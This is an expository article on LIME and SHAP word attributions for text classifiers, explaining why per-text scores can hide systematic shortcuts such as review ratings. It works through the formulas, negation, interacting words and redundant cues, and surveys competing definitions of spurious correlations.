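# Sporadic words in LIME and SHAP explanations, and how they hide a text classifier's systematic shortcuts

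## How LIME and SHAP score the words of a text

LIME and SHAP explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Given a text and a classifier, each method assigns every word an attribution score, a number that represents the word's part in the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The two are still the most widely adopted methods for explaining a trained model, according to Zia and Malik (2026) in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*.

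People read these scores to find out whether a classifier has learned its task or only accidental patterns in its training data. The scores sometimes show this, as in the first LIME paper, where a few highlighted words revealed that a classifier was sorting messages about religion partly by their headers. But because of what the scores measure, the top words often change from one text to the next, and many reflect no stable rule. For the same reason, a pattern that influences the classifier across a whole collection can go unnoticed in the few texts someone inspects.

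### A classifier and a shortcut

A text classifier takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each class. For movie reviews, the classes are usually positive and negative. In SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a software tutorial, the classifier gives one review a 0.924 probability of being positive and 0.076 of being negative. Researchers often use the IMDB collection of movie reviews, half of which are positive and half negative. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, reached 93% accuracy on it with BERT, a language model from 2018.

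A shortcut is a surface pattern that affects a classifier's prediction but is not part of the task. For example, a classifier uses a shortcut if it labels a review negative because the reviewer wrote "4/10" at the bottom, regardless of the text above it.

Ebert and colleagues found such ratings in at least 12% of IMDB reviews. A rating can give the label away when the label was derived from it. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), an early study of the task, a program extracted the reviewers' own star or number ratings and converted them into labels.

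Sentiment classifiers do pick up on ratings written in reviews. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) built a program that searches for a small edit that reverses a prediction. Given a glowing review that ended in "7/10", the program changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the classifier switched from positive to negative. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of ratings on 100 reviews. Deleting the rating flipped BERT's prediction for 9% of the reviews. Inverting it, so that a 1 became a 9, flipped 34%, and replacing it with the opposite extreme flipped 38%.

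Pezeshkpour and colleagues count a reviewer's own rating as an artifact, even though it may be good evidence of what the reviewer thought, because the task is to infer sentiment from free text. A model does not learn every surface pattern in its data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched automatically for exploited surface patterns and found none on sentiment.

### LIME: delete words at random and fit a line

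LIME sends texts to the classifier and collects the probabilities it returns, so it needs no access to the classifier's internals. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) set out the default procedure for text in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*.

Given a review with $d$ distinct words, LIME makes $n$ altered copies of it, 5,000 by default. For each copy, it picks a random number $s$ between 1 and $d$, then deletes every occurrence of $s$ randomly chosen distinct words. This is a form of masking, which means deleting a word or replacing it with a neutral placeholder to see how the output changes. LIME records each copy as a row of zeros and ones, $z_i$, with a 1 for each distinct word still present and a 0 for each one deleted.

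The classifier then processes all the copies. Call its output for copy number $i$, say the probability of "positive", $y_i$.

A copy that has lost nearly all its words is hardly the same review any more, so LIME counts it for less. It measures closeness by the cosine distance between the copy's row and the row of ones that represents the intact review. Mardaoui and Garreau show that the resulting weight depends only on the share of distinct words deleted:

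$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s_i/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

Here $\nu$ sets how fast the weight falls as more words are removed. At the default, $\nu = 0.25$, the weight is about 0.98 for a copy missing a tenth of its distinct words, 0.50 for one missing half, and 0.02 for one missing nine tenths.

Last comes the fit. LIME looks for the linear model that best predicts the classifier's outputs from the zeros and ones, with the close copies counting most:

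$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \left(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

The squared term measures the difference between the classifier's output for a copy and the linear model's prediction. The $\lambda$ term penalizes large coefficients. By default $\lambda$ is 1, which has little effect when the model is fitted to 5,000 copies of a text with a few dozen distinct words, and Mardaoui and Garreau set it to zero in their analysis. The fitted coefficients $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_d$ are the attribution scores. A word with a positive score pushes this review towards the class in question, and a word with a negative score pushes it away.

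Users normally see only the few words with the largest weights. In the original version of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a fixed number of words, $K$, with a regression method that drops weak predictors, and then fit weights for those words alone. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still describes random deletions followed by weighted regression as LIME's default.

A regression coefficient is a slightly opaque thing to hand to a reader, and there is a plainer way to see what it holds. Suppose $\nu$ is very large, so that all copies count about equally. Then, as Mardaoui and Garreau prove, the score of word $j$ is roughly proportional to

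$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid w_j \in x] \;-\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid w_k \in x]$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a random copy $x$ and $w_j$ is the word. The first part is the average output over copies that still contain the word. The second is the typical value of that average for the other words. So "superb" scores high if the copies that kept "superb" come out clearly more positive than the copies that kept some other word.

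### SHAP: add words in every order and average

SHAP starts from the game theory problem of how to divide a payoff fairly among players who join a game one after another. Each player raises or lowers the payoff by an amount that may depend on who has already joined. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed giving each player the average of their effects over all possible orders of joining.

For a text, the tokens are the players, as the software guide shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis* puts it, and the payoff is the classifier's output. Write $N$ for the set of words in the review and $v(S)$ for the output when only the words in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

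$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket holds the change in output when word $i$ joins the words in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those words come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the words before $i$ and $(|N|-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange the words after it, out of $|N|!$ orders of the whole text. In a three-word text, a word comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third. When it comes second, either of the other two words can come before it, so each of those two cases has weight one sixth.

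Computing $v(S)$ requires first deciding how to represent an absent word, for example by deleting it, blanking it out or replacing it with something typical. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) judge that this is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based scoring.

Shapley values are attractive partly because the scores of all the words sum to the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output with every word absent. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among all methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one score per word, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the scores add up correctly, a missing word gets a score of zero, and a word's score never falls when the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every combination of words. LIME also produces one score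 per word, but its inventors chose its weights by rule of thumb, and its regression with those weights does not in general return the Shapley values.

Exact computation is infeasible for all but very short texts, because the sum runs over every subset of the other words and each additional word doubles the number of subsets. Twenty words have about a million subsets. The IMDB reviews that Ross and colleagues edited averaged around 230 tokens, and a text of that length has roughly $10^{69}$. Zia and Malik put the practical limit at a few tokens, though they note that a faster exact algorithm exists for models made of decision trees.

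So SHAP estimates. The simplest way is to draw some random orders, add the words one at a time in each, and average the changes. Lundberg and Lee found a more economical one, Kernel SHAP, and it brings the method surprisingly close to LIME. It too makes masked copies, gets the classifier's output for each, and fits a weighted linear model. The difference lies in the weight. For a copy that keeps $k$ of $M$ words, Kernel SHAP uses

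$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

With this weight and no penalty on the coefficients, the regression gives the exact Shapley values if it uses every possible copy, and an estimate of them if it uses a sample. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Kernel SHAP also gives high weight to nearly empty copies, because they show a word's effect almost in isolation. In a ten-word text, a copy that has lost one word and a copy that has kept only one word each have a weight of 0.1, seventy times that of a copy with five words left.

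### Two words worked through

A made-up example shows both calculations. The review is "superb, overlong". The classifier starts at a probability of 0.50 for "positive", adds 0.30 if the text contains "superb" and subtracts 0.10 if it contains "overlong". Masking a word deletes it, so there are four possible versions of the text.

| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
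| superb | 0.80 |
| overlong | 0.40 |
| superb, overlong | 0.70 |

Two words can be added to an empty text in two orders. Adding "superb" first raises the output from 0.50 to 0.80, and adding it second raises the output from 0.40 to 0.70. Both rises are 0.30, so their average, the Shapley value of "superb", is also 0.30. Adding "overlong" changes the output by 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 if it is added first and by 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is −0.10. The two values add up to 0.20, the difference between the outputs for the full text (0.70) and the empty text (0.50).

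Without the penalty, LIME's linear model can reproduce the table exactly with suitable values of $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The empty version gives $\beta_0 = 0.50$. The version with only "superb" then gives $\beta_1 = 0.30$, and the version with only "overlong" gives $\beta_2 = -0.10$. These values also give 0.70 for the full text, so the model has zero error on every copy and the weights on the copies make no difference. LIME therefore returns 0.30 and −0.10, the same scores as SHAP.

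The agreement also holds for more than two words. Mardaoui and Garreau show that LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of those models. They also show that when a model only detects whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and all others 0. A classifier that adds up fixed contributions from single words is a sum of such models, each multiplied by its word's contribution, so LIME's score for each word equals that contribution. Shapley values do too, because adding a word changes the classifier's output by the same amount whatever order the words are added in.

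This agreement depends on masking meaning the same thing in both calculations. In SHAP's documentation example for a linear sentiment model, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value in this review and its average value. If "superb" occurred in a tenth of all reviews, that rule would change the 0.30 above to 0.27. The two methods can also give different scores when words interact, so that their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects, because no linear model then fits the whole table.

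### One text at a time

LIME and SHAP both score words by masking parts of a review. A LIME score measures how much the classifier's output tends to differ between masked copies that keep the word and those that lack it, giving the most weight to copies with few words masked. A SHAP score measures how much the output changes, on average, when the word is added as the review's words are restored in random order. Both methods make all their masked copies from the one review being explained, and they use other reviews, if at all, only to supply replacement values for the masked words.

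A score of 0.30 for "superb" therefore applies to only one review, and the word may have a different effect in the next. A local explanation like this covers a single prediction, while a global one describes how the model behaves in general. Ribeiro and colleagues made this distinction in 2016, noting that a feature that matters globally may not matter for a given text, and vice versa. Ebert and colleagues give an example from a task in which a classifier judges whether one sentence contradicts another. In their example, the word "not" gets a very high score in one pair that the classifier labels a contradiction. The classifier might have learned to predict a contradiction whenever "not" appears, or it might have interpreted this particular pair correctly, with "not" as the deciding word. The highlighted pair would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking many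 more inputs.

Masking also measures only the effect of removing a word, not of replacing it. In the ratings test of Pezeshkpour and colleagues, deleting the rating flipped 9% of predictions, while replacing it with the opposite extreme flipped 38%. Deletion presumably flipped fewer because the rest of a review usually agrees with its rating, so the classifier can make the same prediction without it. A score based on deletion can therefore understate how much a false rating would change the prediction.

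### "Posting" and the newsgroup classifier

A local explanation can still uncover a shortcut, and the best-known case is in the first LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, an old collection of posts to internet discussion groups. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out messages from the same collection.

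LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion or atheism. In the training data, "Posting" occurred in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Removing the headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then used the names of frequent posters.

To see how this habit affected accuracy outside the newsgroups, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class. The classifier's accuracy on them was 57.3%, not far above guessing. They then removed many of the suspect words by hand and trained a second classifier, which did worse on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by newsgroup accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages. Crowd workers with no training in machine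 learning were good at picking the better one when they saw explanations from both side by side. Accuracy on the web pages also rose when other workers marked words for deletion over three rounds of retraining.

The same paper also gives some evidence that LIME finds the right words when those words are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, with each model using at most ten words for any one review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. These models are far simpler than BERT, so the test provides little evidence about how the scores behave on a large network.

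In the newsgroup case, the highlighted words raised the suspicion, but the rest of the evidence came from other work. LIME's scores for one message could not have shown that "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training data. That count, in turn, does not show whether the model uses the word. Ravuru and Srivastava make the same point about "never". The word is associated with the label "contradiction" in a large collection of sentence pairs, with an odds ratio of 2.86, but that figure alone does not show whether a BERT model trained on those pairs relies on it.

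## What separates a sporadic word from a systematic shortcut

A highlighted word may reflect a systematic shortcut in the classifier, as "Posting" did, or it may affect the prediction for one text and very few others. Telling the two apart requires measuring the word's effect across many texts.

### Four measurements

Suppose someone runs LIME or SHAP on $N$ texts and calls a score high if it is among the ten largest in its text, ignoring sign. A pattern, which may be one token or several, occurs in $n$ of the texts. It gets a high positive score in $h_+$ of them and a high negative score in $h_-$. Then

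$$\text{prevalence}=\frac{n}{N},\qquad \text{consistency}=\frac{\max(h_+,h_-)}{n},\qquad \text{sign stability}=\frac{\max(h_+,h_-)}{h_++h_-}$$

A word might occur in 200 of 1,000 reviews, with a high positive score in 30 of them and a high negative score in 20. Its prevalence would be 20%, its consistency 15% and its sign stability 60%. If all 50 high scores were positive, its consistency would be only 25%, but its sign stability would be 100%. The word would seldom matter much, but when it did, it would always push the prediction in the same direction.

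The remaining property, effect under intervention, does not depend on LIME or SHAP. To measure it, someone changes the pattern in many texts, leaves the rest of each text alone, and averages the change in the prediction. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test that work this way. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the true label, so the prediction should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should flip the true label, so the prediction should also flip. A classifier that uses a shortcut fails the invariance test for that pattern.

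A sporadic token is one that scores high in some explanations but has low consistency, or that occurs too rarely for anyone to estimate its consistency. "Sporadic token" is not an established term. A shortcut is systematic if it moves the prediction the same way across many of the texts containing it. Whoever applies these definitions has to choose the cut-offs for "low" and "many".

A sporadic word can still be part of a systematic shortcut, because "sporadic" describes the word's scores and "systematic" describes the classifier's behavior. For example, a classifier might depend on a pattern even though the pattern's tokens score high only occasionally.

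### Rare is not the same as unreliable

| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Common | a rating such as "4/10" that pushes the prediction towards "negative" wherever it appears | "and", which is in most texts and among the top words of a few |
| Rare | an actor's name that shifts the prediction in every review that mentions it | a minor character's name that occurs in 20 reviews out of 25,000 and scores high in two |

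The rarer a word is, the less precisely we can estimate how consistently it scores high. A word that scores high in all three texts where it occurs has an observed consistency of 100%, but a word with a true consistency of only 37% would also score high in all three about one time in twenty. A word that occurs in thirty texts would need a true consistency of 90% to score high in all of them that often.

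Published methods treat rare words in opposite ways. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (Java, Shahid and Agarwal, 2024) ranks words by how strongly they are associated with a label, minus a penalty for frequency, and treats the top-ranked words as spurious. In its example from movie reviews, "good", "bad" and "Nolan" are all associated with a label, and the penalty singles out "Nolan" because it is the rarest. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues, 2023) drops any pattern that occurs in fewer than 100 of the texts used to measure its effect. A director's name could therefore rank first in one method and be dropped untested by the other. Frequency is also a poor guide to whether a word is a legitimate reason for a label. A penalty on common words moves "execrable" up the spurious ranking as much as "Nolan", even though "execrable"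 is a good reason to call a review negative.

### Hard cases

An actor's name can be rare and still be a systematic shortcut, because "systematic" refers to what happens in the texts that contain the pattern, however few they are. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, shifted a sentiment classifier's predictions by planting actors' names in 0.3% of its training reviews. Such a rare name is hard to find by reading explanations. If it occurs in 0.3% of reviews, someone who reads twenty explanations at random has about a 6% chance of seeing it once or more. Anyone who already suspects the name can still test it with an intervention, by inserting it into as many reviews as they like.

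Common function words raise the opposite problem. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) lists the twenty tokens that LIME selected most often, including underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". This count mixes prevalence with consistency. Suppose "and" occurs in 900 notes and is a top word in 50 of them, while a drug's name occurs in 40 notes and is a top word in all of them. The count ranks "and" first, though its consistency is under 6% and the drug name's is 100%. Filtering out function words brings terms such as "pain" and "blood" to the top of the clinical list, but it also removes "no", which matters a great deal in "no chest pain".

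The rating "4/10" may be split into the tokens "4", "/" and "10". None of these is reliable alone, since "10" also occurs in "9/10" and "4" in "4 hours long". Someone who measured consistency token by token could record three sporadic tokens and miss the shortcut they form together, so the measurements have to apply to patterns. Haraguchi and colleagues let a sequence of tokens count as a single trigger, but a rule such as "any rating below five" is too abstract for their method.

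The word "terrible" is reliable and common, but it belongs to the task. Ravuru and Srivastava tested words of this sort in the IMDB reviews. Their program picked out ten word patterns that raised the odds of a label about fivefold on average, and eight of them occurred often enough to test. A language model then rewrote reviews to remove the pattern but keep the sentiment. BERT's probability for the associated label fell by less than one percentage point on average, and none of the eight patterns counted as exploited. Replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" would presumably have changed the prediction a good deal, as it should. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on the edit, and only an edit that preserves the true label can expose a shortcut.

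### Correlation, reliance and legitimacy

Someone who calls a word a shortcut claims that it correlates with the label in the data, that the model relies on it, and that this reliance is illegitimate. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Counting shows whether a word correlates with a label. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three origins of a correlation between a label and a feature such as a word. The label may produce the feature, as when a reviewer who disliked a film adds "2/10". A hidden common cause may influence both. Or the collection process may favour texts in which the two occur together, so that they correlate in the dataset even if they do not elsewhere.

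It takes an intervention to establish whether the model relies on the word, and Ravuru and Srivastava found that some strong correlations go unused.

No measurement of the data or the model can settle whether the reliance is illegitimate. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to find out what researchers object to when they call a correlation spurious. Some papers raised more than one objection. The most common, in 126 papers, was that the correlation does not generalize to new data. Researchers objected in 104 papers that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it is harmful, and in 53 that a human would not use it. Only 12 papers used the textbook statistical criterion, that the relation is not causal.

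The same pattern can be a shortcut by one of these standards and not by another. A rating in a movie review is irrelevant if the task is to infer sentiment from free text. But a human reader would use it, it harms nobody, and it generalizes to any site where reviewers write ratings. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends almost entirely on how one defines the task.

### Is every correlated word spurious?

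*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes the strictest position. It argues that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label. With two classes, that means $p(y\mid x_i)=0.5$ for every word $x_i$. Even "amazing" violates this rule because it is more common in positive reviews. The word can also appear under negation or in sarcasm, and a competent reader would not decide on it alone. The paper concedes that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants accurate labels, but objects to treating that accuracy as evidence of understanding.

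They also explain why such correlations are everywhere. Imagine that people who create a dataset start from balanced examples but discard a fraction $r$ of those in which a given word appears with the "wrong" label. The share of the word's examples with the "right" label then rises from one half to $1/(2-r)$. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share unchanged and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. To detect it, they compute

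$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share, $p_0$ the share expected without bias, and $n$ the number of occurrences. A word that occurs four times, always in positive reviews, gets $z=2$. A word that occurs 10,000 times, 53% of them in positive reviews, gets $z=6$. With a vocabulary of 28,000 words and the strict correction they apply for testing so many at once, the threshold is about 5, so only the common word passes.

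In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction, the words with the strongest evidence of a tie to one label include "for", "to" and "there". These associations affect models too. Gardner and colleagues tested an SNLI-trained classifier on single-word inputs. Its average probability for a class was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most clearly tied to that class than for the 50 least tied to it. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the words in context. Still, a function word that occasionally scores high in explanations may carry a weak signal that the model has learned.

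Eisenstein (2022) replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* that these correlations are not all alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive sentiment in reviews like "the pizza was amazing". It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but much harder to imagine any who use "amazing" as an insult. In causal terms, the label depends on "amazing" but is invariant to "pizza", because changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses the sentiment, while changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves it the same.

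Eisenstein used a toy grammar to show that a label can also depend on words that do not correlate with it. If reviewers use "isn't" in exactly half of positive and half of negative reviews, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment alone, yet changing either one can flip it. Every word would be uninformative only under this perfect balance, which almost never occurs in real language. A word must therefore correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but correlation alone is not enough. Deciding whether a correlated word is spurious also requires knowledge of the task, for example that the sentiment of a review should not depend on who the actors are.

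*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a different argument against the strict position. Its example has four training texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often in positive and negative texts, but a model can still memorize the pairs and misclassify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". The argument for balancing single words therefore also applies to pairs, then to triples, and a dataset balanced for every combination leaves a model nothing to learn.

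*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) divides features more finely, by necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is how likely the true label is to change if the feature changes. Sufficiency is how likely the feature is to produce the label when added to a text that has a different one. "Titanic" in a movie review is low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model has to use it together with its context and is wrong to predict "negative" whenever it appears.

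The strict definition is too broad to help someone reading explanations, since nearly every highlighted word correlates with something. Eisenstein's criterion better fits the idea of a pattern that is not part of the task. The statistical test is still a good way to establish the correlation.

### How recent papers define a shortcut token

The dispute did not produce a common definition. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) divides tokens into genuine (those that causally affect the label), spurious, and useless for the prediction. Java and colleagues adopt this division. The stock example of a spurious token is "Spielberg". *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) points out that the name correlates with positive reviews but expresses no sentiment.

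In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) define spurious tokens from the data alone. A token qualifies if its presence leaves far less uncertainty about the label than the presence of other tokens does. A strong sentiment word could also meet this definition, and they acknowledge that some shortcuts are meaningful.

In *RAZOR*, Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024) note that shortcuts have no uniform definition and propose one that applies within a single document. A set of tokens is a shortcut if the classifier makes the same prediction from those tokens alone as from the whole text, the prediction is wrong, and the set contains no more than half the text's tokens. This definition can include a one-off mistake, but it excludes systematic reliance on certain tokens when the resulting prediction is correct.

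Haraguchi and colleagues come closest to a definition across texts. They count a pattern as a shortcut if it meets three conditions. In a second dataset, the model must predict the same label for more than 50% of the texts containing the pattern. That prediction must be right more than 70% of the time on data like the training data, and the model must do clearly worse on texts containing the pattern in the second dataset than on that dataset as a whole. By these rules, "worst" is a shortcut. A classifier trained on tweets labelled 97.5% of Amazon reviews containing the word as negative, and its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 25.4 points lower on those reviews than overall. Many reviews mix praise and complaint, and Haraguchi and colleagues infer that the model picks up one and ignores the other. Relying too heavily on "worst", a word relevant to the task, is a real fault but a different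 problem from relying on "Spielberg".

### Three premises and a conclusion

The worry that sporadic words hide shortcuts comes down to this argument:

1. LIME and SHAP scores describe one text.
2. The top words vary between texts for reasons other than a stable rule in the classifier.
3. Readers take the top words as evidence of such a rule.
4. So readers overlook a real shortcut.

Premise 1 is definitional, since it follows from how the two methods compute their scores.

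Premise 2 is empirical. The relevant evidence is a word that occurs in two texts and scores high in only one, or whose score changes when someone reruns the method on the same text. Zia and Malik note that researchers have documented such instability in LIME. Variation in the top words alone does not establish the premise, because different texts contain different words, and the top words would therefore change even for a classifier that added up fixed contributions.

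Premise 3 is an empirical claim about people, which no analysis of the scores can confirm.

Statement 4, the conclusion, does not follow from the other three. Readers could draw false rules from sporadic words and still notice a shortcut highlighted beside them, as they might have with "Posting". For the conclusion to hold, the shortcut must also score low, occur in too few of the texts they inspect, or look too harmless to notice. How often that happens is again an empirical question, and some evidence suggests that shortcuts can score high. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) reports average SHAP scores for 100 Yelp reviews containing planted shortcuts. Planted single words pushed the prediction towards their associated class much more strongly than other tokens did, and their scores shrank when the planted correlation was weaker. But the experimenters knew which words to look for and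 averaged over 100 texts, advantages that a reader of a few explanations lacks.

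## Why the same word scores differently in different texts

A classifier can follow the same rule in every text and still produce explanations whose top words keep changing. This happens when the effect of one word depends on which others are present. For example, "good" makes "a good film" more positive but doesn't do the same for "not good". LIME and SHAP still give "good" a single number in each text, and that number includes part of its interactions with the surrounding words.

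### Dividing joint effects among words

Game theory offers a way to break a classifier's output into separate effects of single words, pairs, triples and so on. These effects go by the name of Harsanyi dividends, and *HarsanyiNet* (2023) traces them to John Harsanyi's work of 1963. With $v(S)$ again standing for the output when only the words in $S$ are present, the dividend of a group of words $T$ is

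$$I(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S)$$

The dividend of a single word is the output for that word alone minus the output for an empty text. For a pair, it is $v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})+v(\emptyset)$, the effect the two words have together beyond their separate effects. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) likewise describes the dividend of a larger group as the extra benefit its members bring by acting together rather than alone or in smaller groups. The dividends of all the groups in a text add up to the output for the full text minus the output for the empty one.

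A word's Shapley value is its share of these dividends. As *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves, each group's dividend is split equally among its members:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

Adding words one at a time gives the same result. A group's dividend enters the output when the group's last word is added, and each word in the group comes last in an equal share of the orders.

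If masking a word deletes it, the dividend of "not" and "good" depends only on the classifier's outputs for "not good", "not", "good" and an empty text, so it is the same in every review that contains those two words in that order. Only the other words differ between reviews, and they change which groups "good" belongs to.

### Negation

Suppose a classifier outputs +1 for "good", 0 for "not", −1 for "not good" and 0 for an empty text. The dividends are +1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2 for the pair. Each word gets half of the −2, so in "not good" the word "good" scores 1 − 1 = 0 and "not" scores 0 − 1 = −1. In a text containing only "good", the word scores +1.

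$$\phi_{\text{good}}=1-1=0,\qquad \phi_{\text{not}}=0-1=-1$$

The word "good" scores +1 in "good film", where "film" has no effect, but 0 in "not good". It still influences the output in "not good", but its effects average to zero, because adding "good" to an empty text raises the output by 1 and adding it to "not" lowers the output by 1.

"Not" can look even less reliable. If "bad" alone gives −1 and "not bad" gives +1, then "not" scores +1 in "not bad". Suppose "not" occurs in 200 reviews. It has a high negative score in the 20 that contain "not good", a high positive score in the 20 that contain "not bad", and no effect in the other 160, where it appears beside neutral words. Consistency counts only high scores of the same sign, so it is 20 out of 200, or 10%. Sign stability is 20 out of 40, or 50%, the lowest possible value. By these measures "not" is a sporadic token, although the classifier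 reverses the effect of the sentiment word after it every time.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which contains a double negative. Methods that score single words gave both "never" and "fails" positive scores. This could happen if, for example, the classifier output −1 for "never" alone, −1 for "fails" alone and +1 for both. The pair's dividend would then be 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and each word would score −1 + 1.5 = +0.5. Someone who concluded from this explanation that the classifier treats "fails" as praise would be wrong about most other reviews containing the word.

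### Words that count only together

Suppose a classifier has learned to use the rating "4/10" but receives "4" and "10" as separate tokens. Its score for "negative" is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The pair has a dividend of 1 and the single tokens have none, so each token scores 0.5. In a review that says "10 minutes too long" and contains no "4", the token "10" scores 0.

If "10" occurs in 100 reviews and "4" appears with it in 12 of them, the consistency of "10" is at most 12%, even though the pair shifts the prediction in all 12. An analyst could measure the pair instead, but would first have to suspect that the two tokens affect the prediction together.

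Instead of averaging over combinations, some methods remove one word at a time from the full text. Here, removing either token undoes the whole effect, so each scores 1. The scores total 2, although the output changed by only 1. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses a case like this to show that such scores need not add up to the change in output.

### Words that can replace one another

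Words can also be redundant. Suppose a review contains $m$ cues, any one of which is enough to raise the score for "negative" from 0 to 1. One is a rating that the classifier receives as a single token, and the others are words such as "awful" and "boring".

When words are added in random order, the first cue produces the whole change and later ones add nothing. Each of the $m$ cues is equally likely to be first, so each has a Shapley value of $1/m$. In a linear model fitted to copies of the text in which every word has an independent 50% chance of being masked, each cue has a coefficient of $1/2^{m-1}$, because a cue makes a difference only in copies that lack all the other cues, which happens with that probability. If there are two or more cues, removing one word at a time gives each cue a score of 0, because the remaining cues keep the output at 1.

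| Cues in the review | Shapley value of each | Linear fit with half-masking | Removing one word at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0 |

The classifier uses the rating the same way in all three rows. But when four other cues are present, the rating's score falls to a fifth of its full value under SHAP and to a sixteenth under the linear fit. The methods disagree because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes little sense, since the choice depends on which mathematical properties one prefers.

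Half-masking is a simplification, because LIME gives more weight to copies that keep most of the review. Copies without any of the other cues therefore count for little. For a long review at the default settings, the formulas of Mardaoui and Garreau imply that each cue scores about 0.37 when there are two redundant cues and about 0.05 when there are five.

When the rating's score falls, the scores of the other cues fall too, so the rating can stay among the top words. But suppose the review also contains a word that always adds 0.1 to the output. Shapley values rank that word below all five cues, while the half-masking fit and LIME rank it above them, even though any one of the cues could have ten times its effect alone.

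This makes shortcuts harder to find. The rest of a review usually agrees with its rating, so the rating gets a low score in typical reviews and a higher one in the rare reviews where the rating and the text disagree.

Redundancy also arises in very simple classifiers, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. One such classifier gives each word a fixed weight, adds the weights and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. A word with a weight of 3 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95 on its own. If another word of the same weight is already present, the first word raises the probability only from 0.95 to just under 1. Its Shapley value is 0.45 in a text without the other word and 0.25 in a text with it. Kang and colleagues avoid this cause of redundancy by explaining the classifier's logit, its output before the conversion to a probability.

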